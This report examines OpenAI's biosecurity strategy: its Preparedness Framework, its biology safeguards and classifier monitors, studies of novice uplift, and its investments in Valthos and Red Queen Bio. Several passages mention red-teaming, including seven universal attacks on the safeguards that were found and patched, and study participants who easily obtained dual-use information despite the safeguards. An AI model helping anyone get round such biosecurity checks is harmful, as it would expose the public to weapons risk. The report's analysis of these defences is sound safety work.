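# Red Queen Bio and Valthos in OpenAI's biosecurity strategy

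## OpenAI's warning about biology and its own safeguards

To reduce biological risk, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tries to stop its AI models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It also offers biodefence researchers models with fewer restrictions than the public versions, and it has invested in two startups: Valthos, which writes software for detecting biological threats, and Red Queen Bio, which plans to design medicines with AI models. This work is difficult because biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and tools can be used for good or harm.

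The main events took about a year:

- 18 June 2025: OpenAI warns that its coming models could help people with little expertise make biological threats, and describes its safeguards.
- 17 July 2025: OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent, the first model it treats as having "High" capability in biology.
- October and November 2025: OpenAI backs Valthos, then Red Queen Bio.
- April 2026: OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research.
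- May 2026: OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that gives selected builders of biological defences access to GPT-Rosalind.
- 4 June 2026: OpenAI publishes a biodefence action plan.

### How the Preparedness Framework works

"High" is a term from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging when a model could cause severe harm and what safeguards it then needs. The second version (*Preparedness Framework*, 15 April 2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

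In biology, a model counts as High if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The help must also go beyond what that person could do with unlimited use of the tools that existed in 2021. Researchers call this kind of difference uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. The level above High is Critical, for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or that could carry out the whole engineering of a biological threat with no human involved. At that level, OpenAI commits to halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

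To classify a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a study in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle biological samples and chemicals).

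If OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High, it has to show before release that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff write down each way the harm could happen, what would prevent it and how well that protection works. They can argue that users cannot extract the dangerous help, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI must also secure the model against theft.

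The panel only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members, makes the final decision and can decide without it. The board can reverse him. The framework is vague throughout about how much safety is enough. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the listed safeguards against misuse "fine directions" but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". That criticism seems fair, because OpenAI sets a pass mark for each safeguard case by case and the framework itself contains none.

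The policy also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk. This implies that OpenAI expects its own restrictions to achieve less once other companies catch up. At the High level in biology, every listed measure concerns OpenAI's own models. The policy mentions contributing to "pandemic preparedness" only at the Critical level, although for cybersecurity it mentions a similar contribution to outside defences at High. Nothing in the policy obliged OpenAI to pay for anyone else's biological defences in 2025.

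The framework may soon change. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. This followed a security incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a new model, Astra, nearing the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. Who carries out the policy is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

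### The statement of 18 June 2025

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a post on its website, OpenAI said that it expected upcoming models to reach the High capability level and that it did not want to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It granted that an attacker still needs a laboratory and sensitive materials, but added that "those barriers are not absolute". Fortune (2025) described High as OpenAI's "highest risk tier", but the Critical level is higher.

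Most of the statement concerns OpenAI's own models. OpenAI trains them to refuse plainly harmful requests. Dual-use requests are harder, because a legitimate virologist and a would-be attacker may ask the same question. For these requests, OpenAI gives the general public high-level explanations but withholds step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory troubleshooting. Monitors on all products that use its most advanced models block responses that look unsafe and trigger automated review, with human review where needed. OpenAI can then suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police.

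To find gaps in its safeguards, OpenAI works with red-teamers, people who try to break them as a determined attacker would. Most expert red-teamers cannot tell whether a biological answer is dangerous, and most biologists have little practice in breaking models, so OpenAI pairs them up for the most sophisticated tests. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who had them could run the model without OpenAI's monitors. It protects them with access controls, monitoring and a programme against insider threats.

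OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards do not cover other companies' models. It wrote that not every organisation would take the same precautions, and that capable biological AI could become widely accessible while tools for synthesising genetic material were also spreading. It therefore announced a biodefence summit for July, where government researchers and non-governmental organisations would discuss dual-use risks and how its models could speed up defensive research. It was also drawing up rules for giving vetted institutions access to its "maximally helpful" models. This arrangement, known as trusted access, would support work on medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, antibodies, drugs and diagnostics used against biological threats. OpenAI also called for better screening of synthetic DNA orders, earlier detection of new pathogens, infrastructure that can withstand biological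 threats, and investment in biosecurity.

In a later passage that points towards Valthos and Red Queen Bio, OpenAI wrote that advances in AI and biosecurity would be "fertile ground for founders to build new mission-driven startups". It said safety and security were becoming services and sectors of their own that "will pencil out for investors", and promised: "We will be actively involved in accelerating this."

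In this passage, OpenAI forecasts that somebody will pay enough for biological defence to give investors a return, but it doesn't say who the customers would be or offer any figures. It also makes an open-ended commitment, since "accelerating" could mean money, access to models or just encouragement. Money was at least part of it, because by November OpenAI had invested in two such companies. The passage matters because OpenAI published it four months before the earlier of those investments, in a document about the dangers of its own products, and publicly described defence against those dangers as a business that it would help to grow.

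### ChatGPT agent and the models after it

ChatGPT agent can browse websites, run code and carry out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report released with it, treated the model as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and each new one was slightly better, so OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold without any one of them looking decisive. Fortune (2025) presented this precaution as a finding, taking the label to mean that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices.

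The test results were mixed enough to explain the hesitation. The agent did no better than earlier models at virology troubleshooting, though all of them beat the human average. It scored highest of the models OpenAI compared at fixing faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. The clearest gain was in a test by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, against an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Seven outside experts thought the agent could greatly speed up people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

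OpenAI also tried to measure novice uplift directly. People without a biology background took written quizzes about two known biological threats, one with ordinary web search and one with ChatGPT agent. On one topic, the average score was 44.7% with web search and 50.5% with the agent. On the other, it was 37.8% with web search and 36.9% with the agent. OpenAI concluded that there was no large effect, but the study had the statistical power to detect only large effects. Participants also used the product with safeguards in place, so the result is better evidence about the product than about what the underlying model can do without them.

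Before the High label, OpenAI could argue that its models were too weak to be dangerous. From ChatGPT agent onwards, its argument depends on the safeguards working. A filter picks out conversations about biology, and a second model then judges whether a response is dangerous. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second model caught about 84% of the dangerous material, and roughly a third of what it flagged was harmless. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven "universal" attacks, which defeat the safeguards across many different questions, and OpenAI patched them. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI's decision to apply the High label without definitive evidence as an example for other developers.

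OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording for gpt-5-thinking, and it treated all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as High. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an outside test of the strongest of the three, found that the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best performers on that test refuse more than 90%, helped by safeguards both within and around the model.

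OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published the model's scores on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. It bases the tests' thresholds on the performance of human experts. Because the model refuses many questions, OpenAI also calculates an upper bound on its score by counting each refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
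|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Repairing published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Repairing unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again called the High classification precautionary and said that further wet-lab studies might change it. Astra passed three of the four tests, and it passed the tacit-knowledge test only if refusals count as right answers. Some scores were well above those of earlier models, but OpenAI attributed this mostly to safety training, which makes Astra refuse more often, rather than to greater capability. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of four tests for Critical capability in biology, although it did reach Critical in cybersecurity. So fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still classing its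 models as High in biology out of caution, without a demonstration that a novice could use one to create a biological threat.

### What novices can do with AI

OpenAI's threshold concerns what people can do, but in most of its tests, models answer questions. Two studies from 2026 instead gave novices access to AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. Four of the 77 people with AI completed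 the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

With only nine completions, the trial's results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6, so they cannot rule out a doubling. Other measures suggested a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

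The results are very different for biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems that involved no laboratory work, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little trouble obtaining dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

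That study also has weaknesses. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written problems, switching between working with and without AI, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding problems, usually one each. All of them knew whether they were using AI. Still, enthusiasm is unlikely to explain an effect that large, and the result is compatible with the laboratory trial. Models from 2025 helped novices a great deal with biology done on a computer and, as far as anyone could measure, only a little with laboratory work.

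Making a biological threat is bench work, so the trial by Hong and colleagues is the closer test of what High means. It gives weak support to the June 2025 warning for the models of that time, which OpenAI itself placed on the cusp. It settles little about Astra, because the laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the companies had already released newer models when the results appeared in February 2026. That lag is probably the best argument for OpenAI's habit of classifying models first and confirming later. It also means that the premise behind the two investments is still reasonable but not directly proven.

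### Rosalind Biodefense and the June 2026 plan

In July 2025, OpenAI outlined a plan for trusted access, under which vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences would get detailed answers to dual-use questions while the model continued to block help with weapons. The plan became a product in April 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and medical research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the company's aim as "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that favour defenders. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has championed the same idea under the name d/acc.

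Under the programme, OpenAI sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind and gives launch support to developers of biological defences. One of them, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA and flag dangerous ones, including new designs. It is unclear whether Valthos or Red Queen Bio is also among the first developers. Alongside the programme, OpenAI extended access to public and non-profit institutions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California is studying how AI can help it find and test countermeasures, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development, has access for its work on developing vaccines faster.

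The action plan came a few weeks later. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) contains five actions:

1. Expand trusted access for government teams, national laboratories, universities, non-profits and "responsible companies".
2. Speed up research on medical countermeasures, in projects where expert partners can check what the models produce.
3. Support early-warning systems that combine genetic sequencing with clinical, agricultural and environmental data.
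4. Help with diagnostics and with planning for outbreaks, including protection that involves no medicine, such as better masks and cleaner indoor air.
5. Measure both how far AI raises the risk of misuse and how far it improves defence, and publish the findings where that is safe.

A footnote bars partners from using the models for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread.

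In the plan, OpenAI mostly offers its models, along with expertise and evaluations. It looks to governments to fund the testing of results and to support manufacturing. OpenAI does not list buying shares in startups among the five actions, and it names neither Valthos nor Red Queen Bio. This is a little odd, because the two companies work on early warning and countermeasures. The closest OpenAI has come to giving a written basis for the investments is still the closing passage from June 2025, where it forecast that such companies would be profitable.

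## Valthos and its software for detecting biological threats

The first biosecurity investment that OpenAI discussed publicly was in Valthos, a software company in New York. Valthos worked in private until 24 October 2025, when it announced itself with nine staff and $30 million from the OpenAI Startup Fund and the venture capital firms Founders Fund and Lux Capital. It is developing software to spot dangerous pathogens early and help experts update medicines against them.

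### Founders and investors

Kathleen McMahon, the chief executive, used to lead the life sciences division of Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to governments, armed forces and businesses. Her co-founder, Tess van Stekelenburg, is an investor at Lux Capital with degrees in computational neuroscience and biology. She had looked for years for a biodefence company to back before she decided to start one, according to Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI backs a new venture trying to thwart AI bio attacks*, which appears to be a repost of Bloomberg's launch story. Others on the founding team came from Palantir, Google DeepMind and two biomedical research centres, the Broad Institute and the Arc Institute.

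Reports differ on who led Valthos's $30 million seed round, its first substantial sale of shares to investors. MergerLinks (2025), a database of business deals, credits the OpenAI Startup Fund alone. Built In's *Valthos Secures $30M Seed Funding for AI Biodefense Systems* (2025) credits all three investors. The market-research firm BCC Research credits OpenAI and Lux in a press release reproduced in Simplify's *Valthos*, a company profile on a jobs site. PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*, which draws on the company's own launch post, lists the three investors without naming a lead.

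Lux was probably involved first. One of its partners called Valthos a Lux "incubation" on the day of the launch, and Lux Capital's *Tess van Stekelenburg* lists Valthos among the companies in which Lux invested first. Founders Fund also had a personal connection through its partner Delian Asparouhov, who had known van Stekelenburg since Lux backed a company he founded.

None of these accounts gives OpenAI's share of the money. *OpenAI backs biosecurity startup Valthos with $30 million funding* (2025) names all three investors, though its headline could suggest that OpenAI paid the full amount.

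The OpenAI Startup Fund is a venture fund for young companies that build on AI. When OpenAI announced it in 2021, the plan was for OpenAI to manage the fund while Microsoft and other partners supplied the money. If the money for Valthos came from similar sources, OpenAI chose the investment but others paid for much or all of it. In that case, Valthos would not be a clear example of an AI company paying for defences against its own products.

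Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a reason for the investment similar to the company's June 2025 statement. "There needs to be a system of countervailing technologies out there," he said, and he suggested that OpenAI might do more in biosecurity. His comments explain why OpenAI would want companies like Valthos to exist, but not why it expected this one to succeed.

### How the software would work

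McMahon thinks the United States lacks analysis more than data. In June 2025, she argued that the country already sequences a lot of genetic material from the environment but lacks the capacity to interpret it, according to TBPN Digest's *Ex-Palantir life sciences lead Kathleen McMahon on the rising bioterrorism threat* (2025), a summary of an interview. At the launch, she acknowledged that the country also lacks a full picture of which pathogens are circulating, but still saw the critical gap in turning data into a response, as TBPN Digest's *Valthos raises $30M from Founders Fund, Lux Capital, and OpenAI* (2025) reports.

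The planned software combines data from government and commercial sources, such as air and wastewater monitoring, and looks for anything unusual. When it finds a suspicious genetic sequence, it works out what organism the sequence comes from and what that organism might do. It then forecasts how the pathogen will change, so that analysts can prepare for what will be circulating in two weeks as well as what is circulating today. Finally, it proposes changes to a medical countermeasure and estimates whether the new design will work, before anyone pays for expensive tests. Valthos plans to leave manufacturing and distribution to partners such as drug companies.

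Valthos intends to build partly on existing AI. Its ad for an applied AI engineer, *Member of Technical Staff*, lists adapting existing biological models and training them further as part of the work. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences in roughly the way a chatbot learns from text.

Suppose that a new strain of flu starts to spread in a port city one winter. If the software worked as planned, the response might go like this:

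| Step | What the software would do | What other people would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather signals | Combine the sequencing results with other health data and flag a flu sequence that is becoming more common each week | City workers collect wastewater, and a laboratory extracts and sequences the genetic material |
| Characterise the sequence | Match it to a known family of flu viruses and point out changes in a protein that antibodies attach to | Virologists test whether existing antibodies still block the virus, and health officials decide whether to warn hospitals |
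| Predict changes | Rank the variants most likely to spread over the next two weeks | Laboratories sequence new samples, which show whether the forecast was right |
| Update a countermeasure | Propose new versions of an existing vaccine and estimate which would work best | Scientists make the candidates and test them in cells, in animals and, where regulators require it, in people |
| Hand over the design | Send the chosen design and the supporting data to a drug maker | Regulators review the vaccine, factories produce it, governments buy it and clinics give it to patients |

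The work in the right-hand column takes most of the time in this example. In Sequoia Capital's *Arc Institute’s Patrick Hsu on Building an App Store for Biology*, Hsu, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, calls testing in animals and then in people "the real bottleneck" for AI-designed medicines, because it takes years to get them through regulation. Better software could help a little here by stopping companies from testing designs that would fail, but it can't make a trial participant's immune system respond sooner.

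Regulators already let manufacturers change the strain in an approved flu vaccine each year without repeating the full set of trials. Valthos's promise to "update medicines in real time" is much more plausible for a disease that has a vaccine like this than for one with no approved vaccine or drug, which an attacker with a choice would probably prefer.

The early steps are more clearly software problems, but difficult ones. Wastewater contains genetic material from an enormous number of harmless organisms, many of them uncatalogued. If the software examined 10,000 unusual sequences a week and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, its users would get ten false alarms a week. Over a decade, that would be about 5,000 false alarms and perhaps one real emergency. Users would soon stop paying attention unless the software also ranked its warnings well.

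Forecasting could mean two different things. Estimating which of several known variants will be most common in two weeks is feasible with enough samples, because each variant's recent growth is a good guide. Predicting a mutation nobody has seen yet is much harder, and may be harder still for an engineered pathogen, because a model trained on natural evolution would have fewer close relatives to compare it with.

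McMahon's view that analysis matters more than data also has a limit, because software cannot find a pathogen where nobody took a sample. Other groups collect samples themselves. SecureBio, for example, has a detection project alongside its tests of AI models, and Kaufman (2026), in *Transcript*, describes how the project grew from a concept into a running system. Valthos could be useful to such projects, but it also depends on somebody continuing to fund them.

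### The argument that fast responses deter attacks

"The only way to deter an attack," McMahon said at the launch, is to "know when it's happening, update countermeasures, and deploy them fast". This is a form of deterrence by denial. If doctors can recognise a disease within days and treat it soon afterwards, a pathogen released by terrorists will kill far fewer people. A would-be attacker who knows this has less reason to spend years on the attempt. The threat of punishment is less reliable, because a small group may expect to escape or may not care about surviving.

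The argument seems right, but it depends on several conditions. The attacker has to know about the defence and believe that it works, so a government that kept its detection system secret would lose some of the deterrent effect. The attacker also has to care about the number of deaths, and some might settle for panic and economic damage. Finally, the whole response has to be fast. Early detection would still help officials isolate patients and hand out masks, but a vaccine that arrived a year later would do little to deter attackers. Valthos is working on detection and part of the design of countermeasures, but deployment, the last item on McMahon's list, depends almost entirely on others.

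"Only" is also too strong. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report built on a related idea, has a separate chapter on attribution (finding out who was behind an attack) and treats it as a deterrent in its own right. A state that expected investigators to trace a pathogen back to it would have a reason not to attack, even if the victim's medical response was slow.

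McMahon argues that the threat is urgent because "it's easier to make a pathogen than a cure," and she believes that AI is widening the gap. Some of her supporting claims go further than the evidence. According to TBPN Digest's summary from June 2025, she said that models like Anthropic's Claude 4 could coach non-experts through weapon-making steps that a public search would not reveal. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that summer found no clear advantage for novices with AI. By October, McMahon was saying that small teams of graduate students could now engineer a pathogen. The trial neither supports nor contradicts this, because graduate students in biology are not novices.

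Valthos could be useful even if it never deterred anyone, because earlier warning would also help with natural outbreaks. These are far more common than attacks, and a good defence can't deter people who cause them by accident or simply by travelling.

### Customers and results so far

McMahon expects the US government to be a primary customer. She compares Valthos to Palantir rather than to Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, and she plans to sell to officials and companies the way she learned to at Palantir. Palantir is known for sending engineers to work beside its customers and fit the software to their data and habits. Valthos has advertised for the same role, which both companies call a forward deployed engineer. This approach suits public health agencies, whose data is in systems that don't work together, but it takes a lot of labour, so a company with about ten employees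 can serve only a few customers.

Valthos' job ads give some idea of its progress. In Valthos' *Business Development, USG* (2025), posted that December, the company was still "building a platform" and wanted someone to win government contracts, starting with biodefence programmes at the Department of War, as the US administration now calls the Department of Defense. By 1 May 2026, in Valthos' *Growth Operations* (2026), it described its customers as federal agencies, national laboratories and pharmaceutical companies. It did not name them or specify whether they were paying for the software or trying it out. The person hired would also "help shape and source funding for new biodefense programs", so Valthos apparently hoped to draw on some budgets that did not exist yet.

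That job included managing outside lobbyists, but six weeks later Valthos ended its contract with the lobbying firm Invariant. It had paid Invariant $40,000 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Legis1, a political news service. Invariant had lobbied Congress to include language on AI and the detection of biological threats in the annual defence policy bill. Legis1 found no sign that Valthos had hired another firm. Valthos may have moved the work in-house, got what it wanted or decided that lobbying was a poor use of its money.

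Valthos wanted the government as a primary customer, but Simplify reports that HigherGov, a database of government contracts, showed no federal contracts for the company on 14 September 2026, nearly a year after its launch. This is only weak evidence that Valthos has no federal users, since the profile appears to be automated and such a database can miss subcontracts, informal trials and classified work.

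The Department of Defense requires a cloud service to hold a security authorisation called Impact Level 5 before it can handle certain sensitive but unclassified data. Simplify lists the lack of this authorisation as a risk to Valthos's sales, although a small company can sometimes get around this by running its software on a larger provider's approved cloud.

Valthos has stayed small. Built In's *Valthos* lists ten employees, while Simplify lists 11 to 50 and showed eight open positions on 7 November 2026. Simplify still lists only the original $30 million funding round.

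Simplify mentions a technical brief from 16 September 2026 but doesn't describe its contents. The launch coverage and the two job ads from December and May contain no measurements of how well the software works, and no examples of an outbreak it caught early, a forecast that proved correct or a redesigned medicine that passed a laboratory test. One recruitment site, in the profile above an ad for Valthos' *Member of Technical Staff*, says the company's algorithms can suggest treatments "in hours, rather than weeks", but cites no test to support this.

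Valthos could test some of this without waiting for an emergency. It could run the software on old wastewater data from the weeks before a known COVID-19 variant became dominant, then publish how early the software flagged the variant and how many false alarms it raised. It could also publish its two-week forecasts in advance and let outsiders score them. The updated medicines would be harder to assess because Valthos would need a partner with a laboratory.

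## Red Queen Bio and its plan to design medicines with AI models

Red Queen Bio makes and tests possible medicines in the laboratory, which Valthos would need a partner to do. It plans to use AI models to design antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise and block viruses, and to have them ready before an outbreak. The company launched on 13 November 2025 with a $15 million seed round led by OpenAI.

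### The move out of HelixNano

Red Queen Bio's founders, Nikolai Eroshenko and Hannu Rajaniemi, have been building another biotechnology company, HelixNano, since 2016. It develops medicines from mRNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. HelixNano also worked with OpenAI to test the biological risks of AI models, as Seetharaman (2025) reported in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*.

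Rajaniemi wrote in a launch post on X that, while working with OpenAI, the founders had been surprised to see models invent new laboratory methods. They concluded that AI might become superhuman at designing drugs, and then worried that it might become superhuman at designing viruses too. So they spun Red Queen Bio out of HelixNano to work on defences. Eroshenko is its chief executive and Rajaniemi its executive director, although at the launch Rajaniemi still called HelixNano his "main gig".

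Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Red Queen Bio on the deal, confirms that OpenAI led the seed round. The other investors were Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures. Red Queen Bio is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Rajaniemi wrote that its governance puts this mission ahead of any single partnership.

Red Queen Bio's name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place. Two unrelated companies, RQ Bio and Red Queen Therapeutics, have similar names. RQ Bio raised $115 million in June 2026 for its antibody to prevent flu (Alvarado, 2026, *Investors pour $115M into RQ Bio*). Red Queen Therapeutics' chief executive is Mark Mitchnick (BioWorld, *Items Tagged with 'Red Queen Therapeutics Inc.'*).

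### Defensive co-scaling

Rajaniemi wrote that traditional biodefence deals with fairly static threats on flat budgets. If AI keeps making new threats possible, a defender with a fixed budget and fixed methods will fall behind. He proposes tying both defensive technology and its funding to the forces that drive AI progress, which he calls defensive co-scaling.

The technical half of Red Queen Bio's plan is a pipeline that should improve whenever AI models do. The company works with AI developers to identify threats that the developers' models might make possible, then tries to build countermeasures in advance. The pipeline combines the leading models with automated laboratory equipment and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The reward could come from an experiment, such as a test of whether a new antibody sticks tightly to a virus protein. If it does,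 training makes the model more likely to produce similar designs. A better model from OpenAI would improve the starting designs, and more computing power would increase their number.

For the financial half, Rajaniemi wants governments to create market incentives, as they have in other safety-critical industries, because he doesn't expect them to increase their biodefence budgets exponentially. He also wants to borrow ideas from catastrophe insurance. An insurer charges more to cover a house on a flood plain, which gives the owner a reason to pay for flood defences. Similarly, if AI developers had to insure against pandemics that their models helped to cause, their premiums could rise as the models became more capable, and they could reduce them by paying for countermeasures. Rajaniemi didn't propose a specific scheme. He wrote that the company was "committed to cracking the business model",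 so it presumably didn't have one yet.

His argument for co-scaling rests on the claim that biological risk "grows exponentially with AI capabilities". He gave no measurements for this, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found at most a modest benefit for novices using models from 2025. But co-scaling can make sense without exponential growth, as long as the risk grows faster than defences would on ordinary budgets, which is much more plausible.

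A more serious problem is that much of biological defence is physical. In *Biosecurity Strategy* (2026), Scharfman and Strahle argue that AI helps attackers more than defenders because defensive infrastructure improves more slowly than computing. Red Queen Bio's automation might speed up the early experiments, but its medicines would face the same slow trials and manufacturing as Valthos's designs. An attacker also needs a laboratory, but doesn't need to show that the product is safe or make enough for a whole country.

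### Two disagreements with d/acc

Rajaniemi wrote that d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's programme for speeding up defensive technology, had very much inspired co-scaling. In the 2023 essay that introduced d/acc, Buterin argued that people should deliberately favour technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. The "d" can stand for "defence", but also for "decentralisation" and "democracy", because Buterin wanted protection that did not require handing more power to a central authority. Clean indoor air, for example, protects people against many diseases at once and is hard to use as a weapon.

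Rajaniemi disagrees with d/acc on two points. He doubts that anyone can build purely defensive capabilities first, and thinks defences "have to piggyback on general capabilities". He also doubts that decentralisation alone can keep defenders ahead, and said that writing *Darkome*, his near-future biotechnology thriller, had partly changed his mind on this.

The first point is much more convincing for medicines than for defence in general. A model needs dual-use knowledge of proteins to design an antibody, but masks and air filters already work without AI. The disagreement also affects what kind of company Red Queen Bio can be. If defence has to build on the most capable general models, defenders depend on the few companies that own them, which is close to the concentration of power that Buterin hoped to avoid.

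### The GPT-5 cloning experiment

The company's first published result came a month after the launch. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 tried to improve molecular cloning, a routine way of copying a piece of DNA. Scientists join the piece to a ring of carrier DNA and put the ring into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio used a harmless gene and measured how many correct copies they got from a fixed amount of DNA.

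GPT-5 worked on the joining step over five rounds. In each round it proposed eight to ten reactions, human scientists carried them out, and the best results went into the next prompt. The scientists tested 44 reactions in total. They answered clarifying questions but otherwise gave the model no guidance. For the second step, getting the DNA into bacteria, GPT-5 proposed 13 variants in a single round, without feedback from the results.

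The scientists measured each variant only once during screening, so some of the best results were probably due to chance. When they retested the top eight joining reactions, many did worse. They then ran three independent experiments to validate the best candidate for each step. The new joining reaction was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard one, and the new way of getting DNA into bacteria was 36 times as efficient. Together, they produced a 79-fold gain.

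Most of that gain came from the simpler change, a small adjustment to how the scientists handled the bacteria before adding DNA. Other researchers had already reported a similar idea. The joining reaction is the best evidence of inventiveness, though its gain was less than threefold. It uses two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had combined in a laboratory method before. Either protein alone made the reaction worse than the standard one, but using both made it better.

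OpenAI wrote that the improvements were specific to this setup and that, for most purposes, it did not expect the new joining reaction to compete with the simpler standard method. It also thought its fixed prompts had kept the model exploring new ideas when it could have been refining good ones. OpenAI reported no comparison with human experts who had the same number of attempts, so it is hard to judge how much GPT-5 added. The title of Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) is slightly misleading, since GPT-5 proposed the changes and people did the laboratory work.

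Red Queen Bio and a company called Robot on Rails also built a robotic system that did some of the work in a separate test. It uses a language model to turn a plain-English protocol into actions, then carries them out. The robot ran the standard method and the best joining reaction from GPT-5's first round. The new reaction gave a 2.13-fold improvement, close to the 2.39-fold improvement that human scientists got. But the robot produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did with either method. It could help rank ideas, but it was still a poor substitute for a skilled technician when the amount of product mattered.

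For Red Queen Bio, the experiment is an early demonstration of its pipeline, in which a model proposes something, a laboratory tests it and the model tries again. Each round took only a day or two, and success was easy to count. Designing medicines this way is harder because the final tests involve sick animals and people. Better cloning also helps anyone who works with DNA, including attackers, and OpenAI acknowledged that the results might have implications for biosecurity.

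### Antibodies against influenza

In January 2026, AbTherx, which finds antibodies using genetically engineered mice, announced a partnership with Red Queen Bio (AbTherx, 2026). The mice carry human antibody genes, so they make human-like antibodies when vaccinated. Red Queen Bio chooses the targets and contributes its vaccination methods and AI protein design. It can develop and sell the resulting drugs, while AbTherx receives research payments and possibly milestone payments and royalties. The partners said that within weeks they had found antibodies that bind well, but they did not name the targets or give any measurements in the announcement.

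The partnership makes the company's pipeline look more conventional than its launch post did. A mouse's immune system searches through an enormous number of possible antibodies, and AI can then learn from the results or improve on them. This is a sensible way to start, but better models won't make a mouse respond to a vaccine any faster, so at least that part of the pipeline will not scale with computing power.

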